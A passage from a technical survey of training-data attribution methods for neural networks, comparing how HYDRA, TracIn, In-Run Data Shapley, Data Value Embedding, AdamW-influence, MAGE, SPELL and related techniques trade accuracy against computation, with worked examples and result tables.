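| Score of the point at 3 | | −0.797 | −1.453 | −2.094 |

HYDRA overstates the first step's effect fourfold because it omits the shrinkage from the two later steps, each of which should halve that effect. It overstates the second step's effect twofold and gets the last step's effect right. TracIn's error for the first step is larger still because it uses the query's gradient from that step, when the gradient was larger.

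The same thing happens on a larger scale in real training. With a learning rate of 0.1, 500 later steps reduce an effect in a direction of curvature 0.1 to less than 1% of its original size, so a method that omits the Hessian overstates it about 150 times. An effect from the last few steps, or in a flat direction, needs hardly any correction. Omitting the Hessian therefore distorts comparisons between early and late data, and between examples that push the parameters in steep and flat directions.

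### How much accuracy the Hessian adds

Chen, Li and colleagues prove a bound on the error from dropping the Hessian, but it is too loose to be of much use in practice. With a constant learning rate, the bound is L/λ times their upper limit on the size of the derivative, where L is a limit on the curvature and λ is the strength of weight decay. For L = 1 and λ = 0.0005, the bound is 2,000 times the limit on the derivative, whereas the error from estimating zero for every example would be no larger than that limit.

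They also state that the error disappears in long runs if the learning rate decays exponentially. The three-point model seems to contradict this. Suppose the learning rate starts at 0.5 and halves at every step, with negligible weight decay. Later steps reduce the first direct effect from 0.5 to 0.29, where it levels off because the learning rate has become so small. HYDRA leaves the effect at almost 0.5 however long the run lasts. Its errors for the other steps have the same sign, so they cannot cancel this one.

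The experiments in *HYDRA* were more encouraging. For 500 clothing images and a small convolutional network, the method's scores had a rank correlation of 0.986 with those of the full derivative, compared with 0.820 for influence functions. Its scores had the wrong sign for 1.4% of the images, compared with 13% for influence functions. But in Bae and colleagues' retraining tests on the same dataset, HYDRA and TracIn both did worse than influence functions. Those tests used a different network and measured how well the scores predicted the effects of retraining, not how closely they matched a derivative. Even so, the high correlation in *HYDRA* does not show that the Hessian can generally be left out.

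Both methods are much better at finding mislabeled data. Pruthi and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and ranked the training images by each image's TracIn score on its own loss. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, while two other methods, including influence functions, found fewer than half. Chen, Li and colleagues corrupted 80% of the labels and discarded the 80% of images that seemed least useful. Retraining on the rest gave an accuracy of 72% with HYDRA and 42% with influence functions, compared with 31% when training on all the images.

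A method can pass these tests without accurately predicting the results of retraining. An example's TracIn score on its own loss is a sum of squared gradient lengths, and a wrong label produces large gradients until the network memorizes it. Large gradients can also make misclassified training examples rank high for many different queries, so Pruthi and colleagues removed those examples before looking for influential ones in text and photograph collections.

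TracIn credits both copies of a duplicated example even if removing one would change nothing, so Pruthi and colleagues would not regard disagreement with leave-one-out retraining as a failure. Crediting both copies is reasonable for dividing credit, but it doesn't tell a developer what deleting one copy would do.

A more practical argument for these methods is that they are simple. HYDRA took about 3 minutes to follow 20,000 images through one epoch, compared with 49 hours when Chen, Li and colleagues included the Hessian. Their forward calculation still stores a model-sized vector for each training example, so leaving out the Hessian saves computing time but not memory. TracInCP needs only checkpoints and ordinary gradients.

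### In-Run Data Shapley

In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) calculate scores while the model is training. They apply the Shapley value to one training step at a time. An example's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the groups it could join. Here, a group is any subset of the batch, and its value is the change in the query's loss if only that subset had contributed to the update. An example's score is the sum of its Shapley values over all steps.

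Evaluating every subset would be impractical, so they use Taylor approximations of the loss change. To first order, examples do not interact, and the Shapley value is the TracIn term for that step with its sign reversed. The second-order version gives

−(η/B) · ∇φ · ∇ℓ(z) + ½ (η/B)² · ∇ℓ(z) · H_φ Σ ∇ℓ(zⱼ),

where the sum covers all examples j in the batch and H_φ is the Hessian of the query's loss. If many examples in a batch push the parameters the same way, the combined step may lower the loss by less than the separate terms suggest. The second term divides this difference among them, so near-copies in the same batch receive less credit each.

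This Hessian is of the query loss, not the training loss. It corrects for interactions between examples within one update but does not carry an effect through later updates. Like TracIn, In-Run Data Shapley therefore ignores how later updates change the effect of early data, even in its second-order form.

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing a total that satisfies four fairness axioms. Among other things, the shares must add up to the total, and two examples that contribute equally to every subset must receive equal shares. For the three-step run, in which the test loss fell by 1.367, the scores are:

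| Method | Point at 3 | Each point at 0 | Sum over the three points |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Run Data Shapley, first order | −2.094 | 0.281 | −1.531 |
| In-Run Data Shapley, second order | −1.893 | 0.263 | −1.367 |
| Shapley value from retraining on every subset | −1.550 | 0.091 | −1.367 |
| Exact influence score | −0.797 | 0.188 | −0.422 |

The second-order scores add up to the actual change because the test loss in this example is quadratic. They still differ from the Shapley values that retraining gives, because In-Run Data Shapley starts every step from the parameters that the full dataset produced, even when it calculates the effect of a smaller subset.

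The guarantee therefore covers only how the loss change is divided within a run and does not predict what would happen in a different run. It holds exactly for the Taylor approximation but only approximately for the real loss. On GPT-2, the relative error was generally below 10% for a first-order step and below 4% for a second-order step, and the paper's 2025 conference version reports a rank correlation above 0.94 for the first-order approximation. Two copies of a text in different batches can still get different scores, because they contribute to different updates.

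### Computing scores during training

A direct implementation of In-Run Data Shapley would need a separate gradient for every example, which prevents a GPU from processing the batch together. Wang, Mittal and colleagues avoid this by using the same form of a layer's gradient as EK-FAC, s aᵀ, where a is the layer's input and s the gradient at its output. The inner product of two such gradients is

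(a₁ · a₂) × (s₁ · s₂).

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes about 2,000 multiplications instead of a million. The formula for text is longer because each example has many positions, but the principle is the same. Backpropagation already produces a and s, so the program adds the query to the batch and computes all the inner products in one pass.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues found that computing first-order scores added almost nothing to training time when there was enough GPU memory. The second-order version took about twice as long as ordinary training because it requires another backward pass. Both were over 30 times faster than a direct implementation.

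However, the developer has to choose the queries before training starts. For later queries, Wang, Mittal and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints and approximating the scores from them. For the first-order version, this amounts to TracInCP. Their fast formulas also assume plain SGD. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) addresses this limitation and notes that the original method does not carry over directly to Adam.

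Wang, Mittal and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 small trained on the Pile, a large text collection, with copyrighted material removed. About 16% of the training texts had negative value, meaning that they appeared to raise the loss on the Pile's validation set. Retraining without them reached a chosen test loss in about 25% fewer steps. For a query about mathematics, general web pages helped during the first few steps, then were briefly harmful, and finally had almost no effect. Scientific papers contributed far more to that query than their share of the data.

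Wang, Mittal and colleagues also rewrote training texts more and more freely and tested whether the original still ranked high. Among about 320,000 texts, the original ranked first for a close paraphrase, around 32nd for a heavy one and around 142nd for a new story on a similar topic. A search based on word frequencies ranked it around 20,900th for the new story. They conclude that rights holders may deserve payment for outputs that do not resemble their work. The ranks support a connection by topic, but they do not show how much the text contributed or whether the model would have written a different story without it.

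### Data Value Embedding

Wang, Song and colleagues keep the effect of later steps on earlier data, which TracIn and In-Run Data Shapley omit. Their Data Value Embedding estimates how the final parameters would change if one step had skipped an example:

e = (ηₛ/B) · J_last ⋯ Jₛ₊₂ Jₛ₊₁ · ∇ℓ(z, θₛ).

The embedding e is one term of the unrolled derivative with its sign reversed. It does not depend on the query, so its inner product with any query's gradient predicts the effect of skipping the example. If training used the example several times, the prediction uses the sum of its embeddings.

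To make this computable for every example, Wang, Song and colleagues replace the Hessian at each step with the average of g gᵀ over the batch, where g is the gradient of one example. Multiplying this matrix by a vector v requires only inner products, because g gᵀv = g(g · v). The Jacobians then reduce to a single running matrix M, which starts at zero at the end of the run. Going backward, the program does two things at each step:

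1. For every example in the batch, compute its embedding e = (η/B)(g − Mg).
2. Add e gᵀ to M for every example in the batch.

The matrix M represents how later training changes the effects of earlier examples. If many later examples have gradients similar to g, the term Mg cancels much of an early example's direct effect. Wang, Song and colleagues give the example of an early text about quantum computing. Its influence fades if later texts teach the model similar things, but lasts if it remains one of the few texts on the subject.

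The products g gᵀ can be a poor substitute for the Hessian. Suppose a model predicts heads with probability 0.1, but half the coin flips in the data are heads. The curvature of its loss with respect to the log-odds is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, while the average squared gradient is 0.41. Once the model predicts 0.5, both are 0.25. The substitution works best when the predicted probabilities match the data, which is least likely early in training. For squared error, its accuracy depends on the scale of the errors, and it can fail badly. On the three-point model it gives 0.364 instead of 0.708, though Wang, Song and colleagues intend it for the cross-entropy loss of classifiers and language models.

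The matrix M has a row and a column for every parameter, so large models also need compression. Wang, Song and colleagues save compressed gradients during training and treat each layer separately, ignoring interactions between layers. For the language model Pythia-410M, trained on 1% of the Pile, the embeddings took 171 GB of disk space, compared with 170 GB for LoGRA, an efficient implementation of influence functions.

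Data Value Embedding processed 668 examples per second in this test, compared with 42 for LoGRA. It was faster because the backward recurrence works only on compressed gradients saved during training, whereas LoGRA recomputes all the gradients on the finished model. The recurrence used less than 1 GB of GPU memory, but collecting the gradients during training took about 65 GB. A developer who did not save those gradients would have to repeat the training run first.

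### When in training data matters

Wang, Song and colleagues used the embeddings to compare the influence of data from different parts of Pythia's training, after dividing each batch's influence by its learning rate. They found that influence on the final model was high for data from a very short period at the start, stayed low for a long period, and then rose steadily toward the end.

They attribute the high influence at the start to large gradients, which make each example move the parameters a lot. The gradients soon become much smaller, so later steps remove less of these early effects. In the middle of training, an example's direct effect is modest and many later steps can still reduce it. Few steps remain to reduce the effect of data seen near the end.

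Wang, Song and colleagues found the same effect for a single text in another experiment with GPT-2. They trained the model for three epochs and used a training passage about a military video game as the query. After the first epoch, the most influential training example was a text about war history, but after the second and third it was the passage itself. A method that scores examples only by similarity would rank the passage first after every epoch.

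The estimates for the start of training may also have the largest errors, because they pass through the largest number of approximate Jacobians. Better evidence comes from an experiment that did not use the embeddings and instead chose training data by comparing its gradients with those of validation data at the same step. Choosing data only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as choosing it throughout. Choosing it only at the start, for less than 4% of training, gave about half the benefit. This supports the idea that the start and end matter most, at least for this model and dataset.

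### Errors from the wrong optimizer

Wang, Song and colleagues derived their formula for SGD and used it as a stand-in for Adam. Deng and colleagues measured what this costs in accuracy. They divide the error of step-by-step attribution into three parts:

- **Configuration.** The formula may assume a different optimizer, batch order or learning-rate schedule from the one used in training. A record of the run is enough to correct the batches and schedule, but a different optimizer requires a new formula.
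- **Algorithm.** Even with the right optimizer, a first-order estimate is only approximate for a finite change.
- **System.** Rounding and variable GPU behavior add a small remainder.

To account for the optimizer correctly, Deng and colleagues developed AdamW-influence, which follows an example's effect through the full AdamW state. Its backward recurrence is otherwise like Data Value Embedding's, including the replacement of the Hessian with products of gradients. Its running matrix is three times as wide, which triples the memory for that matrix and the computation per step.

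Compression is harder with Adam than with SGD, because Adam scales each parameter separately, which is not possible once random projection has mixed the parameters together. Deng and colleagues instead keep a random subset of the parameters and ignore the rest. For their language models, they averaged the scores from ten such subsets.

They compared both methods with the measured effects of skipping single examples at single steps. The SGD-influence column shows their implementation of Data Value Embedding, which they name after Hara and colleagues' original quantity. All the models trained with AdamW, and the values are rank correlations:

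| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, digits | 10⁻³ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Same | 10⁻⁵ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 10⁻³ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| Same | 10⁻⁵ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| Same | 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
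| Same | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Matching the optimizer helped in every setting and roughly doubled the correlation for the language models. Deng and colleagues also ran the reverse test, training the fully connected network with SGD at a learning rate of 10⁻³. SGD-influence reached a correlation of 0.707 and AdamW-influence only 0.047, which supports the explanation. Neither formula is better in general, because each depends on training with the optimizer it assumes.

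At high learning rates, even the matching formula predicted poorly. At 10⁻³, the convolutional network's correlation rose only from 0.015 to 0.090. Llama 3.2-1B reached 0.665, but at a very low learning rate and in a run of only 64 steps. The schedule had 100 warm-up steps, so with these settings the learning rate would never have reached its stated value. In a later experiment, Deng and colleagues trained the same model at 4 × 10⁻⁵, nearly seven times its highest rate in the table, but they do not report how accurate the scores are there.

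### Learning rate and remaining steps

A larger learning rate makes each update larger, so a linear approximation of that update is less accurate. The errors then pass through the rest of the run and add up. In the digits networks, Deng and colleagues found that estimates of the parameter change were worse at higher learning rates and for examples from earlier steps. Near the end of training, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates they tried.

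The GPT-2 results suggest that the two factors reinforce each other. Doubling the number of text blocks from 512 to 1,024 also doubled the run from 48 to 96 steps. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the correlation fell from 0.672 to 0.327, but at 10⁻⁵ it fell only from 0.810 to 0.785. The added text may have contributed to the difference, but the same text was added at both learning rates.

Wang, Song and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the error of the unrolled estimate does not grow with the number of steps T if the maximum learning rate is lowered in proportion to 1/√T. This does not contradict the measurements, which compare runs of different lengths at the same learning rate. The proof is for exact unrolling, so it does not cover the errors from replacing the Hessian or compressing gradients.

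Deng and colleagues attribute almost all the error that remains after correcting the optimizer to the first-order approximation, but their experiment does not isolate that approximation. They compare the actual change in the parameters with the change that AdamW-influence predicts, and that prediction also contains error from replacing the Hessian and, for some models, from ignoring parameters. The exact derivative predicted the effect of removing 1% of the data from a fine-tuned GPT-2 almost perfectly, and skipping one example at one step is a much smaller change. This suggests that the other approximations cause a considerable part of the error for GPT-2, although the training settings differed. Computing the exact derivative for the same runs would show how much of the error comes from the first-order approximation.

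### Estimating the error without retraining

Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of the error that needs only the original run. Let d be the predicted change in the parameters at step t, v̂ Adam's corrected average of squared gradients and H the Hessian. Up to a constant, the new error at parameter i is about

ηₜ · (‖d‖² / √v̂ᵢ + (Hd)ᵢ² / v̂ᵢ).

The term with ‖d‖² comes from changes in the curvature as the parameters move, and would arise with any optimizer. The term with Hd comes from Adam's division by the size of recent gradients. Adding these errors over the remaining steps gives a proxy for the total error, and requires one more Hessian-vector product per step. The simplified version that Deng and colleagues tested leaves out how later steps shrink or enlarge an error.

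On the two digits networks, each at two learning rates, the proxy had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true size of the error across 4,992 training examples. It can therefore flag examples whose estimated parameter changes are likely to be far off, but it does not correct their scores. It also measures error in the parameters, which may matter much more for some queries than for others.

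The correlation may also be high partly because the proxy grows with the square of the predicted change, and examples with large effects tend to have large absolute errors even when the prediction is proportionally no worse. Deng and colleagues do not report whether the proxy also identifies errors that are large relative to the effect, which would be more useful for deciding which scores to trust. They have not tested it on a language model either.

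## Costs when many outputs must be attributed

Data Value Embedding and influence functions reuse most of their computation from one query to the next. The exact derivative has to be recomputed for each query, which matters when explaining thousands of outputs.

### One pass per query, or one preparation for all

Reverse mode starts from the gradient of one query, so a new query changes every product in the backward pass through training. Only the saved optimizer states can be reused. A program could replay the training steps once for several queries and share the forward computation, but it would still have to differentiate each step once per query. Based on Engstrom and colleagues' operation counts, that differentiation alone takes as much compute as 1.3 to 2 training runs per query.

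Most of the computation in TRAK and EK-FAC does not depend on the query. TRAK with m trained models computes m gradients for every training example and every query, so with 50,000 training images, 1,000 queries add only 2% to the number of gradients. Ilyas and Engstrom found that fitting EK-FAC's curvature matrix, which every query reuses, seemed to take most of the time.

At 20 to 100 times MAGIC's 15 minutes for one CIFAR-10 query (three to five training runs on an A100 GPU), the two approximations take 5 to 25 hours. If MAGIC's time grows in proportion to the number of queries and the other times stay constant, the order reverses:

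| Queries | MAGIC | TRAK or EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | 5 to 25 hours |
| 20 | 5 hours | 5 to 25 hours |
| 100 | 25 hours | 5 to 25 hours |
| 1,000 | 10 days | 5 to 25 hours |
| 10,000 (the whole test set) | 104 days | slightly more than 5 to 25 hours |

These timings come from the MAGIC paper, which gives one range for both approximations. TRAK's time also depends on how many models it uses. Park and colleagues, who developed TRAK, say it is 100 to 1,000 times faster than comparably effective methods, but that was two years before MAGIC appeared.

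Someone with 1,000 queries therefore has to choose between ten days of computation and the much less accurate scores of TRAK or EK-FAC, unless the exact scores of different queries have enough in common that some of the computation can be shared.

### The influence matrix

To look for such shared structure, Chen and colleagues put the exact scores for k queries and N training examples into one table, the influence matrix Y. It has a row for each query and a column for each example, and each row is one metagradient. By the chain rule, it is a product of two matrices:

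Y = VᵀJ.

The columns of V are the gradients of the queries with respect to the final parameters, which are easy to compute. J is the Jacobian of the whole training run. Column j of J is the derivative of the final parameters with respect to the weight of training example j, which is the vector d_T of the unrolled derivative.

For a classifier with 10 million parameters and 50,000 training images, J has one entry for each pair of parameter and image. That is 500 billion entries, which would fill 2 terabytes. The influence matrix Y for 1,000 queries has one entry for each pair of query and image, so it has only 50 million entries and is easy to store at 200 megabytes. But computing Y requires J, which is impractical to write out.

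Differentiating through training computes the product of J and a chosen vector. A reverse pass multiplies J from the left by a vector of parameters and returns one number per training example, while a forward pass multiplies J from the right by a vector of data weights and returns one number per parameter.

In the three-step run on the points 0, 0 and 3, the model has one parameter, so J is the single row (−0.167, −0.167, 0.708). Every query's scores are a multiple of that row, so one reverse pass is enough for any number of queries. A test value of 2 multiplies the row by −1.125, and a test value of 4 multiplies it by −3.125. A neural network has millions of parameters, but if the rows of its influence matrix lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, a limited number of passes could recover most of the matrix.

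### Measuring a mixture of queries

Because differentiation is linear, the reverse pass can start from Vz, a linear combination of the query gradients with coefficients z. It then returns zᵀY, the same combination of the rows of Y. Bergson's biosecurity experiment averaged many questions into one query, which is a simple case of this.

However, a mixture does not determine the separate rows. Suppose there are two queries and two training examples, and the unknown rows are (8, 6) and (0, 1). A reverse pass with both coefficients equal to 1 returns (8, 7), but many other pairs of rows have the same sum.

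Chen and colleagues estimate each row by its projection onto the measured mixtures, which is the closest vector they can build from those mixtures. With one measurement u, the projection of row Y_q is

(Y_q · u / u · u) × u.

The formula requires the inner product of u with the unknown row Y_q. This equals v_q · (Ju), where v_q is the query's gradient. The vector Ju is the same for all queries, so one forward pass is enough to compute it, by following training while all the data weights change together in proportion to u. Each query then requires only the inner product of v_q with Ju.

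In the example, the inner products with (8, 7) are 106 and 7, and u · u is 113, so the estimated rows are (7.50, 6.57) and (0.50, 0.43). The first is close to the true row, (8, 6), but the second is far from (0, 1). Further measurements improve the estimates, though each adds only the part that earlier measurements did not cover.

Chen and colleagues state their budgets in reverse passes, or replays, and describe their methods as needing no extra computation, but the forward passes still take time. If a Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as a gradient, a forward pass should take about as much as two training runs. Each measurement would then take as much as five to seven training runs instead of three to five.

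### Why two goals need different mixtures

The best choice of mixtures depends on how the scores will be used. One goal is to reconstruct the matrix with the smallest sum of squared errors over all its entries. Because the estimates are projections, this error equals the total squared length of the rows minus the squared length that the measurements capture, so long rows dominate it.

The other goal is a high LDS, averaged over queries. In a nearly linear run, each query's LDS is close to the correlation between its estimated and exact scores. The scores in each row average nearly zero, so this correlation is close to the cosine of the angle between the estimated and exact rows. When the estimated row is a projection of the exact one, the cosine is the fraction of the exact row's length that the measurements capture. Short and long rows therefore count equally in the average.

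The two-query example shows the conflict:

| Mixture of the queries | Measurement | Cosine, query 1 | Cosine, query 2 | Relative reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | (8, 7) | 0.997 | 0.659 | 0.106 |
| 1 to 10 | (8, 16) | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.447 |

Giving the short row ten times as much weight raises the average cosine from 0.83 to 0.89 but quadruples the reconstruction error.

In trained networks, the imbalance is far greater. Chen and colleagues computed every row exactly for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and repeated this for ten seeds. Row lengths spanned 8.6 orders of magnitude, and the longest quarter of rows accounted for 99.2% of the total squared length. For 600 language-model queries, row lengths spanned 7.4 orders of magnitude, and the longest quarter accounted for 77%. A likely reason is that the loss has almost no gradient on a test image that the model classifies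 correctly with high confidence, which makes all of that image's scores tiny.

### MAGE and SPELL

The best mixtures for reconstructing Y are its leading singular vectors, but computing them requires knowing Y. MAGE (Metagradient Approximation by Gram Eigendirections) instead estimates them from the query gradients. It computes the inner products between all pairs of query gradients, takes the leading eigenvectors of the resulting k × k matrix, and measures these mixtures in decreasing order of eigenvalue. This works well if multiplying by J roughly preserves the inner products, so that queries with similar gradients also have similar scores.

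SPELL (Spherical Estimation for the Linear datamodeling score at Low budgets) aims for a high LDS, so it needs the corresponding mixtures after scaling every row to the same length. The true lengths are unknown, and SPELL updates its estimates of them as it goes:

1. Follow MAGE for the first 10% of the budget, or for ten measurements if that is more.
2. Estimate the length of each row by the length of its current projection. Raise very small estimates to the tenth percentile, since a badly underestimated row could otherwise take over the next mixture.
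3. Remove from the query gradients whatever earlier replays have already measured.
4. Divide by the estimated lengths, find the leading eigenvector and measure the corresponding mixture.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Chen and colleagues compared both methods with three alternatives that use the same number of replays. One measures random mixtures, and another measures individual queries until no replays are left. The third, principal component analysis (PCA), sends essentially the same mixtures as MAGE through the reverse pass but skips the forward pass. PCA estimates a query's scores from the part of the query's gradient that lies along the measured directions.

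The models were the CIFAR-10 classifiers and the story-trained language model from their test of MAGIC. On the stories (the TinyStories dataset), each query was the loss on one token after a passage of 512 tokens. The table gives the LDS with 1% of the data removed, followed by the relative reconstruction error, for 500 queries:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 50 replays | CIFAR-10, 100 replays | Stories, 50 replays | Stories, 100 replays |
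|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 0.24 / 0.49 | 0.34 / 0.16 | 0.30 / 0.70 | 0.43 / 0.53 |
| SPELL | 0.34 / 0.84 | 0.45 / 0.78 | 0.39 / 0.82 | 0.55 / 0.73 |
| Random mixtures | 0.25 / 0.62 | 0.36 / 0.32 | 0.32 / 0.82 | 0.45 / 0.67 |
| PCA | 0.15 / 0.53 | 0.23 / 0.19 | 0.23 / 0.71 | 0.34 / 0.54 |
| Individual queries | 0.22 / 0.92 | 0.34 / 0.85 | 0.27 / 0.95 | 0.41 / 0.88 |

With all 500 replays, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.995 on the stories. Each method did best at its own goal. Comparing MAGE with PCA suggests that the forward pass is worthwhile, since it raised the LDS by about half on CIFAR-10 at both budgets.

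SPELL's scores are still much less accurate than the exact ones, and better mixtures would not close the gap. Chen and colleagues calculated the ideal mixtures for scaled rows from the full matrix, which nobody could do in practice. With 50 replays, the scores from these mixtures had an LDS of only 0.39 on CIFAR-10 and 0.46 on the stories, because rows scaled to equal length do not fit well into 50 dimensions.

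For the same reason, accuracy fell as the number of queries grew while the budget stayed at 50. Chen and colleagues say that the computation MAGE and SPELL require depends only on the budget, but keeping the same accuracy for more queries requires a larger budget. With half as many replays as queries, SPELL had an average LDS of about 0.70 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.91 for the exact scores. If the forward passes take as long as estimated above, using half as many replays saves only 17% to 30% of the computation. The methods make more sense at small budgets. Taking 50 measurements for 500 queries would take about a seventh as long as computing the exact scores.

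At those budgets, the natural competitors are EK-FAC, ASTRA and TRAK, which Chen and colleagues did not include. EK-FAC and TRAK reached at most 0.25 on CIFAR-10 in Ilyas and Engstrom's test, but that test used a shorter training run and different queries. It is still unknown whether SPELL predicts better than an influence function for the same computing time.

### Large effects and small ones

Results for separate groups of queries complicate the choice between MAGE and SPELL. Chen and colleagues sorted the queries by the length of their rows and calculated the LDS for each quarter, with half as many replays as queries:

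| Queries | CIFAR-10: MAGE | SPELL | Exact | Stories: MAGE | SPELL | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest rows | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Second quarter | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Third quarter | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Longest rows | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

MAGE was nearly exact for the half of the queries that respond most to changes in the training data. SPELL has the higher average LDS because the score depends only on ranks, so correctly ordering changes of a hundred-millionth in one query's loss counts as much as correctly ordering changes of a tenth in another's. MAGE should be better at predicting the size of the changes in loss, since the expected squared error over random removals follows the reconstruction error. SPELL suits someone who needs a usable ranking for every query, including those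 whose loss hardly changes.

A developer can check which case applies before running any replays by looking at the lengths of the query gradients, which are available as soon as training ends. These lengths ranked the rows almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.999 on CIFAR-10 and 0.996 on the stories.

### Sketching the data instead of the queries

MAGE and SPELL need the queries in advance. Chen and colleagues took the idea for their forward pass from *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026), which uses only forward passes and doesn't need the queries until training is over.

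Gunn's method picks m random directions ψ, each with one entry per training example, and trains once for each direction while tracking how the parameters respond to a change of the data weights along it. To first order, each run yields the vector Jψ. A query that arrives later has an inner product with each of these vectors, and the sum of its scores over a group D of examples is approximately

(N/m) · Σ (v_q · Jψᵢ)(ψᵢ · 1_D), summed over the m directions,

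where 1_D has a 1 for each example in the group and 0 elsewhere. The random errors average out as m grows.

The same runs can also track higher derivatives, so the prediction includes interactions between examples, which sums of influence scores leave out. Each number in the training program becomes a short polynomial, and the coefficients of the final polynomial contain the derivatives. Gunn uses complex random directions because real ones give biased estimates of the higher-order terms.

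The method's error can provably be made as small as desired, but halving it takes about four times as many training runs and stored models. The proof assumes stability, meaning that the higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion shrink quickly. Gunn checked this only on microgpt, a minimal language model trained for 1,000 steps, each on one name. With 500 directions, the method predicted how the loss on the name "max" would change if the 18 names containing an x were left out of training. The second- and third-order versions were more accurate than the first-order one.

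Even a small absolute error may be too large for attribution. In the first-order version, the random error for a group of d examples is about √(d/m) times the length of the query's row, while removing d random examples typically changes the query by about √(d/N) times that length. With m = 500 directions and N = 50,000 training examples, the error would be about ten times the effect. Attribution should work better for groups whose examples all change the query in the same direction, such as the works of one artist, which is Gunn's example.

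*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta et al., 2026) reduces the random error by combining forward-mode and reverse-mode differentiation. It applies forward mode to the program that computes the gradient, so the first-order effects are exact and only the higher-order terms need random sampling. The number of model evaluations then no longer depends on how many parts are scored. But the method attributes outputs to prompt tokens, not to training data. With training data, each backward pass would again have to go through the whole training run and start from a known query.

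### Costs side by side

The table compares the derivative-based methods. An asterisk marks figures that come from a method's own authors. "None" under storage means that a method keeps nothing per example beyond the finished scores. For EK-FAC, ASTRA, SOURCE and TracInCP, queries that arrive later therefore require another pass to recompute the training gradients. The sizes in the last column show only that someone ran the method at that scale, not that it was accurate there.

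| Method | Computation shared by all queries | Added by each query | Checkpoints stored | Storage per training example | Largest model reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact unrolling, all states saved | One training run | A backward pass through training | One per step | None | 300,000 parameters |
| MAGIC | One training run | 3 to 5 training runs* | About 40 for 10,000 steps split into tenths | None | 7 billion (LoRA fine-tuning) |
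| MAGE and SPELL, B measurements | B replays and B forward passes* | One gradient, but accuracy falls | As for MAGIC | B numbers | 92 million (fine-tuning)* |
| Gunn's sketch | 500 forward-mode training runs* | One evaluation on each stored model | 500 final models with their derivatives* | None | microgpt* |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | A curvature fit and one pass for gradients | One gradient | 1 | None | 52 billion* |
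| ASTRA | As for EK-FAC | Usually under 200 iterations* | 1 | None | GPT-2* |
| TRAK | A handful of trained models and a pass for each* | One gradient per model | A handful* | 16 kilobytes per model, for 4,096 numbers | 300 million* |
| SOURCE | Six curvature fits and six passes* | One gradient | 6* | None | 120 million* |
| TracInCP | One pass per checkpoint | One gradient per checkpoint | A few | None | 72 billion (one checkpoint) |
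| HYDRA | One run that follows every example | One gradient | None | A vector as large as the model | Image classifiers* |
| In-Run Data Shapley, first order | Almost nothing beyond training* | A place in every batch, reserved before training | None | None | 124 million* |
| Data Value Embedding | One training run and one backward recurrence | One gradient | None, but compressed gradients from every step | A compressed embedding | 410 million* |
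| AdamW-influence | As above, with a matrix three times as wide* | One gradient | As above | An embedding of a random subset of parameters | 1 billion* |

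## Using the derivative to choose training data

A developer who wants to improve a model often needs only one query, the average loss on the target task. One exact backward pass then scores every training example, which avoids the heavy computation that many queries would require. The developer can then drop examples that raise the target loss (positive scores), add copies of examples that lower it (negative scores), and retrain.

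The scores are reliable only for small changes to the dataset. To make a large change, the developer has to work in small steps, retraining the model and recomputing the scores after each one, which amounts to gradient descent on the dataset.

### Metagradient descent

Engstrom and colleagues call their version metagradient descent. It represents a dataset as a whole-number count for each example in a large pool, where 0 leaves the example out and 2 includes it twice.

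One cannot differentiate with respect to a whole number, so they define a surrogate training run. It uses the current counts and differs from ordinary training only at one step k, where the loss becomes

batch loss + Σ zᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, θ), summed over every example i in the pool.

All the weights zᵢ are 0, so the extra term does not change the trained model. But the derivative of the target loss with respect to zᵢ shows what a little more of example i at step k would do. Examples with a count of 0 also get a derivative, so they can enter the dataset later. The algorithm repeats four operations:

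1. Train a model on the current counts.
2. Compute the derivative gᵢ of the target loss with respect to each zᵢ, using REPLAY to recover the optimizer states after step k.
3. Choose a random fraction p of the examples.
4. For each chosen example, lower the count by 1 if gᵢ is positive and raise it by 1 if gᵢ is negative. Counts never fall below 0.

For plain SGD, gᵢ is a single-checkpoint TracIn score with its sign reversed, except that gᵢ also includes the exact effect of all later steps. The derivative measures the effect of one extra appearance of an example at step k, and the algorithm uses its sign as a guide to the effect of an extra copy throughout training.

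The three-step run on the points 0, 0 and 3 shows why the algorithm changes only some of the counts. The loss on the test value of 2 is 0.633, and θ ends too low, at 0.875. The derivatives are positive for both zeros and negative for the 3. Updating every count gives the dataset 3, 3, which takes θ to 2.625 and the loss to 0.195. Because θ is now too high, all the signs reverse, and the next full update restores the original dataset. Changing one count at a time can instead lead to 0, 3, 3, where θ ends at 1.75 and the loss is 0.031.

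### Results on images and instructions

Engstrom and colleagues first tested metagradient descent on DataComp-small, a competition in selecting training data for CLIP. The organizers fix the model, the training program and the number of steps, and competitors choose the data from a pool of 12.8 million image-caption pairs. The score is an average over 38 benchmarks. Metagradient descent scored 0.22, compared with 0.18 for the previous best entry and 0.13 for the unfiltered pool. It passed the previous best after a few updates, although each update requires training a new model.

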